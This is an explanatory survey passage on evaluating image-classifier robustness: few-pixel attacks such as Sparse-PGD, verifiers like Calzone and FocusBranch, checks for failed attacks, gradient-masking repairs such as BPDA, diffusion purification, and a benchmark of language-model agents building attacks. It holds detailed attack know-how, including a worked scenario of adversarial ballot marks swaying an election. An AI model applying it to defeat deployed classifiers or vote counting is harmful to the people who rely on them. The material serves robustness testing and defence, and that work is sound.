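Random search can beat an attack that uses gradients because a gradual path between two adversarial examples may break the limit on changed inputs. In the linear two-input example with a limit of one changed input, both (0.34, 0) and (0, 0.25) are adversarial examples, but every point on the line between them changes both inputs. An attack that has changed one input therefore can't move gradually to the other without first undoing that change.

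Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, reduce this problem by writing the perturbation as the product of two parts. One part holds a proposed colour change for every pixel, and the other is a mask of ones and zeros that selects at most k pixels. Each iteration of this white-box attack has three steps:

1. Update the colour changes with an ordinary PGD sign step.
2. Update a continuous score for each pixel by following the gradient.
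3. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores, and to 0 elsewhere.

Small changes in the scores often leave the same pixels with the highest scores, so Sparse-PGD draws new scores at random if the mask stays the same for three iterations and the attack hasn't succeeded. Sparse-PGD has a projected version, which updates the colours of only the selected pixels, and an unprojected version, which also updates the others so that they have useful colours if the mask selects them later.

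Sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS for 10,000 iterations each. Like AutoAttack, it skips images that are already broken. It uses a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss because Zhong and Liu found that momentum, an adaptive step size and the DLR loss didn't help when only a few pixels could change. A run on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 148 minutes.

### L∞ robustness barely carries over

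Zhong and Liu tested networks with different kinds of adversarial training, allowing 20 changed pixels, or about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image. The table shows the most robust network of each kind:

| Training | No attack | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞, ε = 8/255 | 84.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
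| L2, ε = 0.5 | 91.8% | 18.8% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| L1, ε = 12 | 80.7% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| L0, with PGD₀ | 90.0% | 4.9% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.5% |
| L0, with Sparse-PGD | 89.8% | 61.8% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

All four L∞-trained networks ended between 5.3% and 6.7%, which is unsurprising because L∞ and few-pixel attacks search almost entirely different sets of images. L1 training with a budget of 12 allows an attacker to turn four pixels from black to white, which may be why it helped more. The table doesn't show whether L0 training protects against L∞ attacks. It also doesn't show how vision transformers would do, because all of its networks are convolutional.

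The robust accuracy of 61.7% in the last row is too high, so it overstates how well training against few-pixel attacks works. Zhong and Liu also attacked what appears to be the same network with two patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which cut accuracy to 46.7%. The patches cover at most 18 pixels, so they are within the 20-pixel limit.

The gap is much larger on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. A network trained with Sparse-PGD kept 61.2% accuracy when Sparse-AutoAttack could change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% against two 10 × 10 patches, which also cover at most 200 pixels. The search over separate pixels therefore missed adversarial examples for about half of the test images.

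On the last network in the table, Sparse-PGD did much worse than Sparse-RS, even though Sparse-PGD had access to the gradients. Zhong and Liu attribute this to gradient masking and note that Sparse-RS was still finding more adversarial examples when it reached 10,000 iterations. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes Sparse-AutoAttack as the most powerful sparse attack, but a test that uses it should also include patches that fit within the same pixel limit.

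### Proving robustness on small images

A verifier can sometimes prove that no few-pixel change will fool the classifier, but this is difficult because there are so many cases to cover. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026, *FocusBranch*), and the pixels in each set can take any values.

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented Calzone, a verifier for this problem, at SPLASH (2023). It groups the small sets of pixels it must check into larger blocks. For example, three blocks cover every pair among pixels 1, 2, 3 and 4: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Calzone lets all the pixels in a block take any value at once and tries to prove that the classifier's answer can't change. A proof for a block also covers every smaller set inside it. If the proof fails, Calzone splits the block, and if a block is down to the permitted number of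 pixels, it uses a slower, exact solver. CoVerD, from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), improves the choice of blocks and allows them to differ in size.

A proof that lets every pixel in a block change is stricter than necessary. Suppose a block has four pixels and a linear lower bound on the margin starts at 1. If changing the pixels can lower this bound by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, changing all four brings it to −0.1, and the proof fails. But an attacker limited to two pixels can lower it only to 0.3, so the block is safe. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses bounds that take the pixel limit into account. On the hardest benchmarks, these made the best existing verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster.

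FocusBranch adds another way to divide the cases, in which only some of the changed pixels must lie in a given set and the rest can be anywhere. One proof can then cover every five-pixel change that includes a particular pixel, which amounts to billions of sets of pixels. Deng and colleagues tested it on images that the networks classified correctly and that an attack had failed to break. With five pixels and a limit of 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch proved robustness in 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for the improved CoVerD and 100 for the original.

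Combining the attack with the proofs gives both an upper and a lower bound on robust accuracy. These are the results for four small networks, on 100 images each:

| Network | 5 pixels, upper bound | 5 pixels, proved | 6 pixels, upper bound | 6 pixels, proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, convolutional | 67% | 67% | 62% | 55% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 68% | 47% | 59% | 13% |
| The same design with L0 training | 70% | 61% | 60% | 29% |
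| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 54% | 32% | 47% | 4% |

For the first network, the lower and upper bounds are equal at five pixels, so its robust accuracy on these images is exactly 67%. L0 training raised the share of images proved robust for the fully connected network by 14 to 16 percentage points but barely changed the upper bound. The training may have made the network easier to verify without making it much more robust.

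On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues considered changes to at most three pixels, because each colour pixel adds three values and the bounds become too loose. They tried ten images on one small convolutional network, which classified nine correctly. Known attacks had failed on five of the nine, and FocusBranch proved four of those five robust.

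## Checking whether an attack has failed

When an attack leaves a high robust accuracy, either the model is robust or the attack went wrong. A tester can check for a failed attack by comparing the result with facts that hold for every classifier. Carlini and colleagues list such checks in their 2019 guide, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives nearly the same ones as signs of masked gradients. An attack that fails a check needs repair, but passing is much weaker evidence that the attack worked. Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass their whole list.

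### Remove the limit on ε

The first check is to run the attack with an unlimited budget, because the correct result is known in advance. At an L∞ budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy must fall to zero. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. The classifier assigns that grey image to one class, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. If an attack leaves robust accuracy at 30% with this budget, it has missed adversarial examples that exist.

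Robust accuracy should also never rise as ε grows, because every change allowed under a small budget is still allowed under a larger one. Plotting the attack's results at several budgets makes such a rise easy to see. A minimum-norm attack, which has no ε, should succeed on every image.

Failing this check doesn't show how wrong the result at the usual ε is. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size, using ten images for each of six published robust models. The attack failed on at least two of the ten images for each model, and they call all six models' evaluations unreliable. That seems too harsh, because later attacks have lowered the RobustBench scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks by less than half a percentage point. An attack can fail in a huge search region and still work well close to the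 image.

### Add steps, then compare with a single step

The next check is to double the number of steps. If robust accuracy falls further, the attack had not converged. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255, although some evaluations have needed a million. They add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

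Stopping an attack early can hide the complete failure of a defence. Pang and colleagues used only ten steps of PGD to test a defence that combines several networks. When Pintor and colleagues repeated that test on 100 images, the defence kept 48% accuracy after ten steps but 0% after 100 steps.

An iterative attack should also do at least as well as a single-step one, since it can correct its direction after each step. If FGSM succeeds on images where PGD fails, PGD is probably stuck. Plotting the loss after each step for one image can show why. The loss that the attack maximises should mostly rise. If it jumps up and down, a smaller step may help.

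### Compare with attacks that ignore the gradients

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a gradient attack should succeed at least as often as the black-box Square Attack. If it doesn't, the gradients are probably misleading. Comparing the attacks image by image is better than comparing averages, because two attacks with similar success rates can fail on different images. Each image on which only Square Attack succeeds is also a useful test case, because the tester knows an adversarial example exists and can investigate why the gradient attack didn't find it.

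Random sampling is the simplest black-box attack, and it can catch a failure that the earlier checks miss. Take the curved two-input classifier, with margin 1 − 3δ1 − 4δ2 + 30δ1², a budget of 0.24 and PGD with a fixed step size of 0.1. PGD got stuck there at a margin of 0.04, yet it passes every check so far:

- With unlimited ε, the second input can rise to 0.3, which gives a margin of −0.2, so the attack succeeds.
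- More steps leave the margin at 0.04.
- A single step of 0.24 does worse, with a margin of 1.05.

About one in 580 points within the budget is an adversarial example, so a random sample of 10,000 would include around 17. On an image with thousands of values, random sampling reveals only much cruder failures of an attack, and finding no adversarial examples is weak evidence that there are none.

The last check is to try adversarial examples made on another model. They shouldn't succeed where the direct attack fails, because an attacker with full access to the defended model could have submitted the same images. Carlini and colleagues suggest making these examples on the same network without its defence, on an adversarially trained network, or on several networks at once.

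Black-box attacks can fail too, most often on models that behave randomly. A defence that rounds its probabilities can also stop Square Attack, which relies on small changes in the scores. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class. It starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, but it requires many more queries.

### A ballot reader that seemed robust

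*Busting the Paper Ballot* shows how several checks can fail at once. The study's undefended classifiers tell filled-in ballot bubbles from empty ones in grey images of 40 × 50 pixels. These are the robust accuracies of one of them, a ResNet-20 whose training data included ambiguous marks. MIM is an iterative gradient attack with momentum:

| ε | FGSM, cross-entropy | MIM, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, changed loss |
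| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 72.1% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 75.1% | 16.6% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 66.8% | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 64.2% | 16.6% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 48.0% | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% |

With a perturbation budget of 255/255, the attacker can turn an empty bubble into a filled one, so no classifier that tells the two apart can be robust at that budget. Yet MIM left accuracy at 16.6% (the study rounds it to 16%), the same as at every smaller budget. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy became less effective as its budget grew, and at 255/255 it was less effective than a single FGSM step.

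The cause was the rounding problem that also affected defensive distillation. For one mark, the network's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. Softmax should give the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer rounded it to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy also became zero. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1 and still produced a usable gradient.

The study replaced the cross-entropy loss with its two-class version of DLR, which keeps only the numerator, the negative of the margin. This change lowered accuracy under Auto-PGD at 255/255 from 64.4% to 0%. The study didn't test the new loss with MIM, so the 16.6% for MIM can't be compared in the same way.

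Repairing a failed attack doesn't always reveal a weak model. Another ResNet-20, trained only on clearly empty or filled bubbles, kept 100% accuracy at every budget under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. With the new loss, accuracy was still 100% at 8/255, but it fell to 50% at 64/255 and zero at 255/255. The first attack had failed, but the second attack's results are consistent with the network being robust to small changes.

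The study's tests with printed bubbles need the same scrutiny. Altered empty bubbles were printed, scanned and passed through a network that removes printing noise. The first ResNet-20 still classified 96.2% of them correctly at 16/255, compared with 0% before printing, and 99.6% at 32/255. Accuracy shouldn't rise with the budget. The likely reason it did is that the attack didn't account for the printer, the scanner or the noise-removing network. An attack that included them might do much better.

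Even a weak attack can matter in an election. Suppose the leading candidate is marked on 45% of ballots, the trailing candidate is marked on 43%, and 12% leave the race blank. A printer puts an altered bubble for the trailing candidate on every ballot, and the classifier wrongly reads it as filled 10% of the time. The trailing candidate gains 1.2 points from blank ballots. Another 4.5% of ballots appear to have votes for both candidates, and if 30% of those voters submit them anyway, the leader loses 1.35 points. The trailing candidate then wins by about half a point, even though the classifier's robust accuracy is 90%.

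### Automatic warnings

Pintor and colleagues turned checks like these into six indicators that a program can compute:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Substitute a smoother operation in the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over random changes |
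| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute but not the defended model | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails without a limit on ε | Change the loss |

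Silent success is a programming error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four popular libraries. In one evaluation it affected a third of the images. AutoAttack has a related problem, because it returns the original image when it fails. Someone who then tests another model on AutoAttack's output is using some unaltered images.

According to Pintor and colleagues, this work inspired AutoAttack's own warnings, which flag problems with an evaluation but don't fix them. One warning is for randomness, which requires the rand version of AutoAttack. Another is for zero gradients, in which case the targeted DLR and Square Attack results are more trustworthy than the cross-entropy result.

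Testers need to take similar care with a model that runs an optimisation loop while classifying. To compute its gradient, the attacker has to backpropagate through every iteration of the loop, and the gradient may shrink almost to zero or grow very large. RobustBench excludes such models, but a tester who has to evaluate one needs an attack designed for it.

Automatic warnings also miss problems. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a framework that checks for gradient masking before running compute-heavy attacks, and reports that 92% of the configurations the framework flags do have masked gradients. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the framework fails to flag.

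### Repairing the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The study broke six of these completely and the other partially, using a different technique for each kind of obfuscation and staying within the limits on attackers set in each defence's paper.

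The first repair is BPDA, the technique that later lowered the MeanSparse scores. Suppose a defence rounds both inputs of the linear classifier, whose margin is 1 − 3δ1 − 4δ2, to the nearest 0.1. A small change usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero. BPDA keeps the rounding in the forward pass but ignores it in the backward pass, which restores the slopes of −3 and −4. With a budget of 0.16, the sign step moves both inputs from 0.5 to 0.66. The defence then rounds them to 0.7, which makes the margin −0.4 instead of −0.12, so the rounding makes this attack more effective.

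For randomized defences, the study averages gradients, as AutoAttack's rand version does. For defences that run an optimisation loop, it changes the variable the attack searches over. If the loop replaces every image with a similar one from a restricted set, the attacker can limit the search to that set. The loop does not change those images, so the attacker does not need to compute gradients through it.

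### Thirteen defences and no common attack

By 2020, developers knew they should design attacks against their own defences, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences whose developers had tried this, all from three leading conferences, and circumvented every one. No single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen. The researchers conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need careful tuning to each defence.

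One of the thirteen was the defence by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so makes the output jump. Pintor and colleagues repaired the attack in three steps:

1. At each step, average the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the current image. The average changes smoothly even where the loss itself jumps, so it shows the broader trend.
2. Keep the best image found. The original PGD attack had thrown away adversarial examples on 23% of the images.
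3. Run the attack for more steps.

Together, these changes cut robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. Auto-PGD, which can adjust its step size but not smooth the loss, left robust accuracy at 35% with the cross-entropy loss and 28% with the DLR loss. The repaired attack still triggered two indicators of failure, so the true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

Pintor and colleagues did the same for six other defences, with 100 test images each. "Original" is the attack that the developers had used:

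| Defence | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Largest activations only | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
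| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

On four of the seven defences, one of the two standard Auto-PGD runs beat the repaired attack or came within two percentage points of it, so a fixed attack is a good first test. But the run that worked sometimes used cross-entropy and sometimes DLR. On the other three defences, both runs left at least 12% accuracy, while a repaired attack left 9% or less. On the detector by Yu and colleagues, DLR did badly because the detector rejected the inputs it produced.

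### Purification

Some defences, called purification, try to remove the perturbation before classifying the image. JPEG compression is a simple example. The defence's developers said they couldn't attack it directly because compression has no derivative, so they made adversarial examples on the undefended network and hoped these would survive compression. The defended model kept 74% accuracy under this attack, as the table shows. Pintor and colleagues used BPDA to attack the defended model directly and pushed the images further past the decision boundary, which reduced accuracy to 1%. They had also given this model a second layer that disrupts gradients, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of compression alone.

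Diffusion-based purification is harder to attack. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little of it at a time. The defence adds noise to the input to try to drown out the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to reconstruct a clean image. This makes an exact gradient harder to compute, because it has to pass back through every reconstruction step. Kassis and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Talluri, traced the apparent robustness of these defences to wrongly computed gradients and too few random draws. When they corrected both mistakes, robustness collapsed, even when the defence purified each image several times and took a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues independently confirmed the finding with a different testing framework, DiffHammer.

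Too few runs per image can mislead a tester even when the gradients are right. If an adversarial example fools the purified classifier in 20% of runs, a test with one run per image will usually count it as a failure. An attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A majority vote would stop this particular image, but the result for majority votes shows that better gradients let the attacker find images that fool the classifier in most runs.

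### Can language models build the attacks?

The claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated dates from before language models could write and run code on their own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these models can now automate such attacks. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent (a language model that can read files and run programs) receives the defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered images.

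General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built a special agent that works through four tasks. The last column gives the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on published defences:

| Task | Completed, out of 51 |
| --- | --- |
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find adversarial examples with one FGSM step | 13 |
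| Extend this to an iterative attack | 11 |

The largest drop in success came at the very start, often because the agent couldn't convert complicated research code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Better coding models should solve many of these software problems.

The later failures are closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. When an iterative attack ran but its gradients were misleading, the agent never found the right repair. In one case, an operation had no derivative, so the agent wrote a replacement gradient derived from the sum of the pixel values. That gradient isn't zero, so it would pass a check for zero gradients, but it gives no information about how to fool the classifier.

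The ranking changed on the simplified defences, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. On the published defences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke only 6 or 9 of 51 (the paper gives both numbers). Results on clean exercises are therefore a poor guide to performance on real research code. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the attack paper didn't help much.

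Attacks cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so a tester can reasonably let an agent try before spending days on a tailored attack. The tester can easily confirm a success by running the altered images through the defended model, but a failure is much weaker evidence, since even the best of these agents failed on 40 of the 51 published defences. These results are from March 2025 and don't cover newer models. Talluri's 2026 review still relies on them when it lists the gap between exercises and real code as an open problem.
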